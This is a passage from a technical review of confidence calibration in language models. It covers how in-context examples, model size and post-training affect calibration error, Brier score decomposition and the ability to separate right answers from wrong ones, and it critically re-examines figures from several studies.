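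*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) is about label bias, and its title uses "calibrate" in a different sense from this report. Zhao and colleagues found that reordering four examples could move GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%. Their method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and then divides each label's probability by its probability for that input. Suppose the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.75 for "N/A" and 0.70 for a real review. Dividing gives 0.70/0.75 = 0.93 for "Positive" and 0.30/0.25 = 1.20 for "Negative". Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives "Negative" a probability of 0.56, so the prediction changes from "Positive" to "Negative".

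This correction is meant to change the model's answers. With four examples, it raised the accuracy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on AGNews from 61.0% to 85.9%. That gain doesn't show whether answers given a probability of 0.56 are right 56% of the time, since a model with no label bias could still be overconfident in every answer.

Contextual calibration is unreliable even as a way to raise accuracy. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (2025) tested it with eight examples on nine datasets. For one model, it raised accuracy from 73% to 84% on AGNews but lowered it from 63% to 33% on financial news sentiment, and average accuracy across the nine datasets fell slightly.

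### Lettered multiple-choice questions

Most of the evidence that in-context examples improve calibration comes from questions with lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues found lower ECE on BIG-bench with five examples from the same task as the question than with none, though calibration was typically good even without examples. Because these questions already list every permitted answer, the examples add less information about the format than they do in SST-2.

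GPT-3 showed a similar improvement on MMLU. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, compared its average confidence with its accuracy in each of the test's 57 subjects:

| GPT-3 on MMLU | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.7% | 43.9% |
| Largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any subject | 24 points | 14 points |
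| Correlation between confidence and accuracy across subjects | 0.63 | 0.81 |

Hendrycks and colleagues still describe the model as miscalibrated with five examples. But the largest gap between average confidence and accuracy in any subject can overstate miscalibration. Some subjects have only 100 questions, so the standard error of their accuracy is about five points, and a ten-point gap in one of 57 subjects could easily arise by chance. Comparing averages can also understate miscalibration, because overconfident and underconfident answers within a subject cancel. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered with 97.5% confidence that human somatic cells contain 23 chromosomes. The correct number is 46, or 23 pairs.

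Even 20 examples, though, did not cure the reluctance of Kadavath and colleagues' largest model to choose "none of the above".

### Judging its own answers

Examples have a larger effect on P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when it judges one of its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated without examples but reasonably well calibrated with 20. They tested it on trivia, arithmetic, word problems, programming and Lambada, a test in which the model supplies a missing word.

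The extra examples improved calibration much more than AUC. One would expect this if the model mostly learns from the examples how often answers of this kind are right. Suppose 20% of a model's programs work, and without examples it gives them all a P(True) between 0.45 and 0.55. Dividing the odds by four turns 0.45 into 0.17, 0.50 into 0.20 and 0.55 into 0.23. Average confidence now matches accuracy, but the answers are still in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

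Kadavath and colleagues also tried a fixed prompt with six worked judgments, three "True" and three "False", which they used for every task. The prompt showed the format clearly but not how often the model succeeds at the task in hand, and calibration was worse than with 20 examples from the task itself. This fits the explanation above, but the number of examples also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base rate. Using 20 examples with a deliberately wrong share of "True" labels would isolate it.

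Showing the model more of its own attempts did improve discrimination. When the prompt listed five sampled answers before asking about one of them, the model was significantly better at judging short answers. It improved less on programs and on word problems with full solutions. Combining five samples with 20 examples gave the best Brier scores of the methods compared.

Models seem to judge their own answers less accurately than answers written by people, because a model has already rated its own wrong answers as plausible by producing them. Consistent with this, models of every size more accurately classified answers as right or wrong when the answers came from smaller models.

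### From zero to eight examples

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples more finely, testing LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 examples. They picked examples at random from each task's training set and averaged the results of ten runs. The table gives the results for the 30-billion-parameter model from the paper's 2024 revision.

| Task | Measure | No examples | One | Eight |
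|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Accuracy | 61% | 93% | 96% |
| | ECE | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.080 |
| AGNews | Accuracy | 37% | 83% | 86% |
| | ECE | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Commonsense QA | Accuracy | 36% | 59% | 65% |
| | ECE | 0.048 | 0.232 | 0.289 |

On SST-2, one example doubles the ECE to 0.163, and most of this error is underconfidence. The model is wrong on only 7% of the sentences, and the overconfident part of ECE cannot exceed the error rate, so at least 0.093 must come from underconfidence. The average confidence is between 0.77 and 0.91, while accuracy is 0.93. The first example raises accuracy by 32 points, but confidence does not rise as much. With more examples, accuracy rises only a little further and ECE falls steadily, to 0.112 at four examples and 0.080 at eight.

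The model's ECE is the same with no examples as with eight, even though it is right only slightly more than half the time without examples and nearly always right with eight. Without examples, the model's confidence is suitably low, so its low accuracy does not raise its ECE.

SST-2 is more typical than AGNews. Zhang and colleagues tested all three model sizes on these two tasks and on RTE and CB, which ask whether a passage supports a claim, making twelve combinations of model and task. Adding the first example raised ECE in ten of them, and going from one example to eight lowered it in ten. Accuracy was higher with eight examples than with none in all twelve. CB has only 56 test questions, too few for a dependable ECE, but without it, ECE still rose with the first example in seven of the nine remaining combinations and fell between one example and eight in seven.

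The improvement after the first example does not always offset the initial increase in calibration error. ECE was lower with eight examples than with none in only four of the twelve combinations.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the number of examples or their variety matters. They compared a normal prompt with one that repeated a single labelled example and one that repeated the example's text but gave its label only once. Repeating the text alone did not help, but repeating the label with it made the model more certain and more accurate. Using different examples helped even more, especially for larger models.

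These results suggest that the label carries most of the information about format, and that a repeated example can supply this information. But a repeated example shows only one label and may bias the model towards it. Only varied examples can show how the labels differ. In all these versions of the prompt, calibration tended to worsen and then improve as the prompt grew.

### A conclusion that changed

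The first version of the study reported that accuracy and calibration error both rise as examples are added, and described this as a trade-off. In the revised version, the error first rises and then falls, so the version matters when citing the paper as evidence that examples harm calibration.

The early figures are hard to believe. With eight examples, LLaMA-30B's reported ECE on SST-2 is 0.458 and its accuracy is 95.8%. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.042 of the ECE, so the average confidence would have to be between 0.50 and 0.58. The minimum for the top answer is 0.50 when there are two options, so the model would have been almost undecided on a task where it got nearly every answer right.

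The AGNews figures contradict each other. With eight examples, average confidence was 0.865 and accuracy was 0.856. The overconfident part of ECE is therefore at most 1 − 0.856 = 0.144. Average confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.009, so the underconfident part must be 0.009 smaller, or at most 0.135. The ECE is the sum of the two parts, so it is at most 0.279, but the first version gives 0.425.

Accidentally applying softmax twice would explain this. Softmax turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and applying it again to those probabilities flattens them. If the top topic has a probability of 0.865 and the other three share the rest equally, a second softmax lowers the top probability to 0.431. Accuracy minus 0.431 is 0.425, exactly the reported ECE. The same calculation gives 0.419 for one example and 0.412 for four, close to the 0.416 and 0.406 reported in the first version. This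 is an inference from the figures, but three close matches are unlikely to be a coincidence.

The revised version still has inconsistencies. One table gives an ECE of 0.163 for SST-2 with one example, and another gives 0.339 for what seems to be the same experiment. The rise and fall across three model sizes is therefore better evidence than any single value.

### Written reasoning as a confounder

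On Commonsense QA, ECE jumps from 0.048 to 0.232 with the first example and stays high instead of falling again. But each example contained several sentences of reasoning before the answer, which led the model to write out its own reasoning, and the prompt without examples had no such cue. The jump could therefore come entirely from the reasoning rather than from having examples in the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave the answer letter after writing its reasoning. If the reasoning ends by favouring option C, the model gives the letter C a probability close to 1, however shaky the reasoning was. One question was what a curious person who is blind and paralysed would do. LLaMA-30B wrote that such a person "can go somewhere to see things" and gave the matching letter a probability of 0.972, but the right answer was "analyse".

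Nakkiran and colleagues found that written reasoning made base models underconfident in mathematics. This differs from the finding of overconfidence because the two results measure confidence differently. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions to a problem lead to answer C, and after each solution the model gives the letter it reached a probability of 0.97. Sampling many solutions gives a confidence of 0.60 in C, while reading the letter's probability after a single solution gives 0.97. The 0.60 is too low if C is right on nearly all such problems, and the 0.97 is far too high if each solution is right only 60% of the time.

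Results on the other reasoning tasks were mixed. ECE rose with the first example on two science datasets, OpenBook QA and World Tree, but fell from 0.204 to 0.154 on Strategy QA, which has true-or-false questions. Prompt length was also a problem, because eight examples with full explanations could exceed the models' context window. On Commonsense QA with eight examples, the standard deviation of the ECE across runs was 0.140, half the ECE itself.

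Base models can have low ECE on Commonsense QA. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports 0.032 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.055 for Qwen3-8B and 0.135 for Ministral-3-8B. These models are newer than LLaMA-30B and were prompted differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of LLaMA-30B's error the reasoning caused. Giving LLaMA-30B the same examples without the explanations would test this directly.

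### Correcting the confidence afterwards

If examples leave a model miscalibrated, one can try to correct its confidence with labelled data. Zhang and colleagues first tried temperature scaling, which makes all confidences more extreme or all less extreme. It didn't work well whether they fitted the temperature on questions without examples, separately for each number of examples, or separately for each exact prompt.

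A single temperature can't correct both overconfidence in some answers and underconfidence in others. Suppose that, because of label bias, a model's "Positive" answers have a confidence of 0.90 and are right 70% of the time, while its "Negative" answers have a confidence of 0.60 and are right 90% of the time. A temperature that lowers 0.90 to 0.70 also lowers 0.60 to 0.54, although it should rise to 0.90. Few-shot prompts can easily produce such errors, since they can create label bias and underconfidence at the same time.

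The method may also have been flawed. The paper's pseudocode divides the model's "original output" by the temperature and then applies softmax, but it writes that output as a probability. Temperature scaling should use the logarithms of the probabilities. Using the probabilities themselves makes 0.90 and 0.99 almost indistinguishable, although their odds differ by a factor of eleven. If the code matched the pseudocode, it repeated the suspected error from the first version.

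Zhang and colleagues had more success with scaling-binning. This method fits a smooth curve that relates the model's probabilities to how often it is right, sorts the fitted values into bins, and gives every answer in a bin the average fitted value. A curve can shift confidences as well as stretch them, and fitting one for each label can undo a label bias. The table shows LLaMA-2-7B's ECE, averaged over the different numbers of examples:

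| Task | No correction | Scaling-binning, range over the three ways of fitting |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.090 | 0.009 to 0.013 |
| RTE | 0.122 | 0.093 to 0.099 |

The gain on RTE may be smaller partly because the test has only 277 questions. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance. The result on AGNews is impressive, but binning leaves only a few distinct confidence values, and a low ECE doesn't show that these still separate right answers from wrong ones.

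Temperature scaling does work in a more recent study, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), and it needs no labelled data beyond the examples already in the prompt. As it processes the prompt, the model predicts each example's label from the examples before it. Comparing these predictions with the true labels shows how overconfident the model is on the task. The method then finds the temperature that minimises log loss on these predictions and uses it to correct the model's confidence on the real question.

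| Model | Average ECE, uncorrected | Temperature from the examples | Trained corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B-IT | 20.9% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

The last column shows results for a small network that Dhar and colleagues trained on other models and other tasks. The network takes the model's confidence in its prediction for each example, along with whether that prediction was right, and outputs a corrected confidence. A correction for label bias, by contrast, raised Phi's average ECE from 25.7% to 27.8%, which is more evidence that the two meanings of "calibration" differ in practice.

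These models had post-training, which tends to make a model consistently overconfident. A single temperature can correct that kind of error, so its success here doesn't contradict its failure on LLaMA.

In the same study, Phi's accuracy rose as the number of examples grew, but its uncorrected ECE improved only mildly. All the correction methods improved with more examples, so the longer prompts contained better evidence about how often the model was wrong, but the model's own confidence hardly reflected it. Picking the examples most similar to the question, instead of random ones, lowered Phi's uncorrected ECE from 25.7% to 18.3%.

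### Open questions and longer prompts

ECE also rises and then falls when the model writes its own answer. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2022) tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002, generally regarded as a base model, on Natural Questions. It measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer.

| Examples | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
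|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 0.117 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| 4 | 38.3% | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.236 |
| 8 | 38.8% | 0.244 | 0.255 | 0.237 |
| 16 | 40.5% | 0.189 | 0.233 | 0.241 |
| 64 | 42.8% | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.245 |

The last column gives accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score the model would get if it always stated its accuracy as its confidence. The model beats this constant forecast by about 0.025 with either two or 64 examples, but does worse than it with eight.

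Accuracy rose by less than two points between two and eight examples while ECE more than doubled, so the increase in ECE must come almost entirely from a change in the model's confidence. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence rose from 49% with two examples to 63% with eight, then fell to 56% with 64. The study gives only one result for each number of examples, so an unlucky choice of the eight examples could have produced the peak. LLaMA's ECE on SST-2 peaked at one example instead of eight.

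Si and colleagues also swapped examples between datasets. The model's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.038 with examples from TriviaQA itself and 0.016 with examples from Natural Questions, while accuracy was almost the same, at 73.8% and 73.0%. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two kinds of examples gave ECEs of 0.250 and 0.241. The examples evidently did not need to match the difficulty of the test, since they mostly showed the model that it should answer with a short phrase, which examples from any trivia collection can do.

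This differs from P(True), where examples from the task itself helped. Each P(True) example labels an answer as right or wrong, so the model can see how often such answers are right. The examples in a trivia prompt show only correct answers, so the model can't tell from them how often its own answers would have been wrong.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Lower ECE does not mean that a model has become better at identifying its mistakes. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) found that more examples lowered ECE but did not lower another measure, the macro-average calibration error. That measure averages two numbers: how far confidence falls short of 1 on right answers, and how far it exceeds 0 on wrong ones. This is the same as

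$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - (\bar{c}_{\text{right}} - \bar{c}_{\text{wrong}})\big),$$

where the two terms in the inner brackets are the average confidences in right and wrong answers. Only the difference between them matters.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.70 in its right answers and 0.40 in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 0.64, well below its accuracy of 0.80. If more examples raise both averages by 0.15, overall confidence becomes 0.79 and nearly matches accuracy. ECE can then fall sharply, but the macro-average error stays at 0.35, and the model is more confident in its wrong answers, on average. The study suggests that something similar happens on questions the model can't solve, where examples raise its confidence without helping it find the answer.

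Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a more extreme case in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, which tested five chat and instruct versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on five classification tasks. With either zero or ten in-context examples, the models were about as accurate when their confidence was low as when it was high, and sometimes more accurate when it was low.

ECE doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes. Suppose one model assigns a confidence of 0.90 to half of its answers and 0.50 to the rest, and is right 70% of the time in both groups. A second model assigns 1.00 to half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 0.80 to the rest, of which 60% are right. Both models have an accuracy of 70% and an ECE of 0.20. The first model's confidence is useless for finding mistakes, while the second's is informative, and lowering it by 0.20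 would calibrate it.

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model processes each question separately and so can't compare its confidence across questions. They got better results by adding other unlabelled inputs from the same task to the prompt and asking the model to label them all together. For Llama 3 8B, this raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the classes, from 0.52 to 0.70, while ten labelled examples raised it only to 0.63. Labelled examples may therefore help partly by showing the model typical inputs.

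Base models do not generally have this problem. With five examples in the prompt, the base models that Wang and colleagues tested on trivia separated right answers from wrong ones well, with AUCs of nearly 0.9. Post-training may not be the only reason for the difference, since the tasks differ, but it does make confidence less trustworthy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, and found the tuned versions more accurate but worse calibrated. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, the ECE on MMLU was between 0.012 and 0.049 for the three base models and between 0.175 and 0.286 for their instruct versions. Results on how chat models respond to examples are therefore a poor guide to base models.

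### When do examples help?

The first examples in a prompt usually raise both accuracy and confidence, and their effect on ECE depends on which rises more. On SST-2, accuracy rose sharply and confidence rose less. On AGNews, the two ended up close. On Commonsense QA, the written reasoning made the model nearly certain of each answer, while accuracy rose only to 59%. On Natural Questions, accuracy barely changed but confidence rose.

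The answer format and the number of examples help to reconcile the favourable results with the others. Kadavath and colleagues compared no examples with five, in a format that already lists the answers. Accuracy has less room to rise in that format. For example, it rose by six points for GPT-3 on MMLU, compared with 32 for LLaMA-30B on SST-2. They also skipped the range from one to four examples, where Zhang and colleagues found that calibration worsened most. If they had tested one example on BIG-bench, they might have seen ECE rise before it fell.

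The effect of examples on calibration depends on how accurate the model is without them. A model that can't yet do the task may have a low ECE because its confidence is also low. If examples enable it to do the task, its confidence must rise with its accuracy for ECE to stay low. A model that already does the task well has less accuracy to gain, so examples mostly change its confidence.

Current base models have less room to improve their calibration on exam questions, where ECE can already be as low as 0.012. The longest prompt in these comparisons had 64 examples, but current models accept far longer prompts than LLaMA did and could be given hundreds. A useful experiment would give several base models from one family the same questions with 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 examples, without written reasoning, and report accuracy, average confidence and AUC alongside ECE. Repeating it with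 many random sets of examples would show whether calibration keeps improving in long prompts or whether the peak at eight examples on Natural Questions was due to the particular examples chosen.

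## Are the gains from scale only gains in accuracy?

The gains from scale are partly gains in accuracy. When post-trained models state their confidence as a number, nearly all of the fall in ECE with size comes from higher accuracy. But Pythia's ECE on MMLU fell with size while its accuracy stayed close to chance, so higher accuracy can't explain every result for base models. ECE also doesn't measure whether the confidence of larger base models better separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

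A larger model can have a lower ECE simply because it is more accurate. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 and is right 50% of the time, its ECE is 0.40. If a larger model also gives every answer 0.9 but is right 80% of the time, its ECE is 0.10. The error falls by three quarters, although the larger model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

ECE can also fall while accuracy stays the same. A model that answers four-option questions with a confidence of 0.5 and gets 26% of them right has an ECE of 0.24. If its confidence drops to 0.3 and its accuracy doesn't change, its ECE falls to 0.04.

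Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend the first case to models whose confidence varies. They imagine two models with the same spread of confidence in their right answers and the same spread in their wrong ones, so that only accuracy differs. If both models are overconfident at every confidence level, then

$$\text{ECE} = \mu_0 - a\,(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0),$$

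where a is accuracy, μ₁ is the average confidence in right answers and μ₀ the average in wrong ones. With μ₁ = 0.95 and μ₀ = 0.85, raising accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers ECE from 0.40 to 0.13. The AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the two spreads.

Accuracy also affects the measurement error in ECE. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* shows that the upward bias from binning is largest when accuracy is near 50%. In a bin of 100 answers, a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.040 if it is right 50% of the time and 0.017 if it is right 95% of the time.

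### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score can be split into three parts, which separate these effects. *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models* (2019) gives the formula for confidence in the top answer. In the notation used earlier for ECE, with ā for overall accuracy, it is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}.$$

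The formula is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Reliability is calibration error computed with squared gaps, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, so higher is better. Outcome uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and it peaks at 0.25 when accuracy is 50%.

The table applies the split to the examples above and to one more model. This model gives half of its answers a confidence of 1.00, and 95% of those are right. It gives the other half a confidence of 0.80, and 65% of those are right.

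| Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.410 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.170 |
| 80% | 1.00 or 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.150 |
| 26% | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.250 |
| 26% | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.194 |

The two models with 80% accuracy have the same ECE but differ in resolution and in AUC (0.50 and 0.73). When confidence is constant at 0.9, the model with 80% accuracy has a Brier score 0.24 lower than the model with 50% accuracy. Better reliability accounts for 0.15 of that difference and lower outcome uncertainty for 0.09. Resolution is zero for both.

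*Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses the same split to compare different questions a model can answer about its own work, such as how confident it is or how much effort the task took. It leaves outcome uncertainty out of these comparisons because it is the same for every self-report from one model on one set of tasks. Models of different sizes have different accuracy, so differences in outcome uncertainty can affect a comparison of their raw Brier scores.

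The confidence that models state often lacks resolution. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024) found that resolution was generally low because most models gave nearly the same score to every answer.

### When accuracy does the work

The clearest evidence that the gains from scale may be only in accuracy comes from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026). The study tested eleven Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TruthfulQA. Each model wrote an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the median confidence stayed between 80 and 100 at every size.

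The table shows the five Qwen2.5 models on ARC-Challenge. The study doesn't list mean confidence, but it equals accuracy plus ECE for a model that is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE | ECE after correction | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.83 | 0.022 | 0.522 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.88 | 0.091 | 0.492 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
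| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.92 | 0.026 | 0.579 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy rose by 58 points and confidence by at most about 11. The rise in confidence alone would have worsened the overconfidence, so the improvement in ECE came entirely from the rise in accuracy.

The correction in the table is Platt scaling, which can shift confidences as well as stretch them. The study fitted it for each model on 200 separate questions. After correction, the 0.5-billion-parameter model had a slightly lower ECE than the 14-billion one, so greater size no longer gave better calibration. The correction leaves the AUC unchanged.

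Temperature scaling is too weak for this comparison because no temperature can move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If a model is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time, its ECE after scaling is still at least 0.5 minus its accuracy. The smallest Qwen2.5 model was right 22.4% of the time on TruthfulQA, so its minimum ECE was 0.276, and its actual ECE after temperature scaling was 0.283. Someone who used temperature scaling to compare model sizes could mistake this limit for worse calibration in small models.

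Qwen2.5's AUC rose with size, from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA, so the larger Qwen models' confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, though still not well. Gemma 3's AUC did not improve on ARC-Challenge. It went from 0.516 at 1 billion parameters to 0.509 at 12 billion, while accuracy rose from 25.5% to 89.2%.

All eleven models were instruction-tuned, and the study measured their stated confidence rather than their token probabilities, which pretraining adjusts directly. The study therefore shows that accuracy alone can produce a strong trend in ECE with model size, but not that it produced the trend in base models.

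Even within one model, where size is fixed, ECE can differ between datasets because accuracy differs while confidence stays the same. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, asked four post-trained models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 99.9 on both TriviaQA and ARC. Its accuracy was 60.3% on TriviaQA and 92.0% on ARC, so its ECE was 0.40 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on ARC.

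Ghosh and Panday compare their results to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves. Their main example is Kimi K2, which had 95.7% confidence and 23.3% accuracy. But it scored only 6.6% on HellaSwag, a four-option test on which guessing would give 25%. An error in reading or scoring its answers is a more likely explanation than a lack of skill, so its ECE of 0.726 is poor evidence about the model's confidence.

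### How a test's difficulty changes overconfidence

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in eleven post-trained language models.

LifeEval is a test in which difficulty can change while the task stays the same. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess.

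On the hardest questions (within one year), the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. On the easiest (within 20 years), their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. From the hardest questions to the easiest, their confidence rose only a little more than half as much as the actual probability.

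If confidence rises with accuracy along a straight line between those two points, the models' average confidence would match their accuracy on a test where they answer about 66% of questions correctly. They would look overconfident on a harder test and underconfident on an easier one.

A fixed test is easier for a larger model than for a smaller one. On the same line, a model with 30% accuracy would be overconfident by 16 points, one with 66% accuracy would be neither overconfident nor underconfident, and one with 90% accuracy would be underconfident by 11 points. ECE would fall with size and then rise again, even though all three models adjust their confidence to difficulty in the same way. Whether a study finds that larger models are better calibrated could therefore depend on how hard its test is.

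LifeEval also holds accuracy nearly constant, because nobody can predict well when a stranger will die. Even the best possible guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average. The last column of the table shows how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. A value of 1 means confidence does not change with difficulty, and 0 means it adjusts fully.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard-easy effect |
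|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.025 | 0.092 |

Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are almost equally accurate, but one has more than ten times the ECE of the other, so accuracy doesn't determine calibration. The two Llama models are the only pair that differ mainly in size. The larger one is 5 points more accurate but 12 points more confident, and its ECE is higher. This is only one pair, and both models are post-trained, but it shows what can happen when accuracy has little room to rise on a test.

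### Accuracy and calibration in base models

Base models seem to adjust their confidence to the difficulty of the task. Kadavath and colleagues plotted expected calibration error (ECE) against accuracy for every BIG-bench task and found no noticeable correlation and no obvious causal connection between the two.

This counts against the simplest form of the suspicion, in which a model is equally confident on every task. If its confidence were always 0.9, its ECE would be 0.50 on a task where it was right 40% of the time and 0.05 on one where it was right 85% of the time, so the plot would show a steep downward line. The plot shows no such line, which suggests that confidence was lower on the tasks where accuracy was lower.

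But the plot compares tasks, and the question about scale is about differences between models. A small model's confidence could follow difficulty less closely than a large one's, and a plot of tasks wouldn't show it. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. A hard-easy effect would make ECE high on both the hardest and easiest tasks, which could leave its overall correlation with difficulty near zero. The plot is therefore stronger evidence against constant confidence than against a hard-easy effect.

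Pythia's results on MMLU are better evidence that calibration can improve with scale without a gain in accuracy, since ECE fell with size while accuracy hardly moved. A model near chance can lower its ECE merely by spreading its probability evenly over the four letters, as the drop in confidence from 0.5 to 0.3 showed. This is still an improvement in calibration, because a calibrated model should spread its probability evenly when it doesn't know the answer.

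The reply is right about discrimination, though, since lowering confidence equally on every question would also lower ECE. A model with near-chance accuracy also has very little to learn about which questions it can answer. If a model has 26% accuracy because it knows the answers to 1.3% of the questions and guesses the rest, identifying exactly which ones it knows would give a resolution of only 0.007, out of an outcome uncertainty of 0.192. Pythia's MMLU scores therefore can't show whether larger models are better at telling which questions they can answer. Correcting each Pythia model's confidence with held-out questions would probably remove most of the size trend.

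Scale may not improve calibration on open-ended questions. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models answering directly were well calibrated at every level of accuracy.

### Matching models for accuracy

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of accuracy from comparisons between models. One of their methods gives more weight to the stronger model's wrong answers and less to its right ones, until its weighted accuracy equals the weaker model's accuracy. Another keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. A third has both models judge the same pool of answers.

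They compared small and large versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS on five tests. Their prompts contained instructions but no examples, so the models were probably all post-trained. The table gives ECE in percentage points on TriviaQA, with the smaller model first. "Samples" means the share of ten answers that agree with the first one, which is close to semantic confidence.

| Models and source of confidence | All questions | Reweighted | Same result |
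|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, stated | 32.8, 20.6 | 32.8, 40.0 | 27.0, 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, P(True) | 25.9, 17.4 | 25.9, 32.5 | 22.6, 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, samples | 8.9, 11.7 | 8.9, 22.7 | 12.2, 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, stated | 29.9, 18.9 | 29.9, 29.5 | 18.3, 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, P(True) | 25.0, 15.6 | 25.0, 29.8 | 14.4, 17.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, samples | 19.4, 17.0 | 19.4, 11.8 | 28.0, 13.9 |

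Across all questions, the larger model leads by 8 to 12 points on stated confidence and P(True). With either control, that lead disappears or reverses. When confidence is measured from samples, the raw differences are under three points and go in opposite directions, which fits the finding that semantic calibration has no clear trend with size. The table omits the GPT-OSS pair because its published figures seem to repeat those from a comparison of low and high reasoning effort, which would leave the two sizes unmatched in reasoning effort.

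Yang and colleagues conclude that raw ECE overstates the advantage of larger models. The table supports this conclusion, but reweighting answers to equalize accuracy overcorrects. A small model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is a large model that gives every answer 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. To bring the large model's accuracy down to 50%, the method gives each right answer a weight of 0.625 and each wrong answer a weight of 2.5. The large model's confidence is still 0.8, so its ECE rises to 0.30, and the method ranks the small model as better calibrated.

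Reweighting assumes, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, that a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones would stay the same if its accuracy changed. A calibrated model breaks this assumption because it becomes less confident when the questions get harder. Reweighting therefore penalises strong models that are calibrated or overconfident. It can also make an underconfident one look better calibrated than it is, which is probably why the ECE of Llama's larger model fell from 17.0 to 11.8 with samples.

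Many of the reversals are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues made 120 comparisons, including some between models with and without written reasoning. At least one of the three methods reversed the ECE ranking in 86 comparisons. Both the original gap and the reversed gap were clearly different from zero in 31 of those 86.

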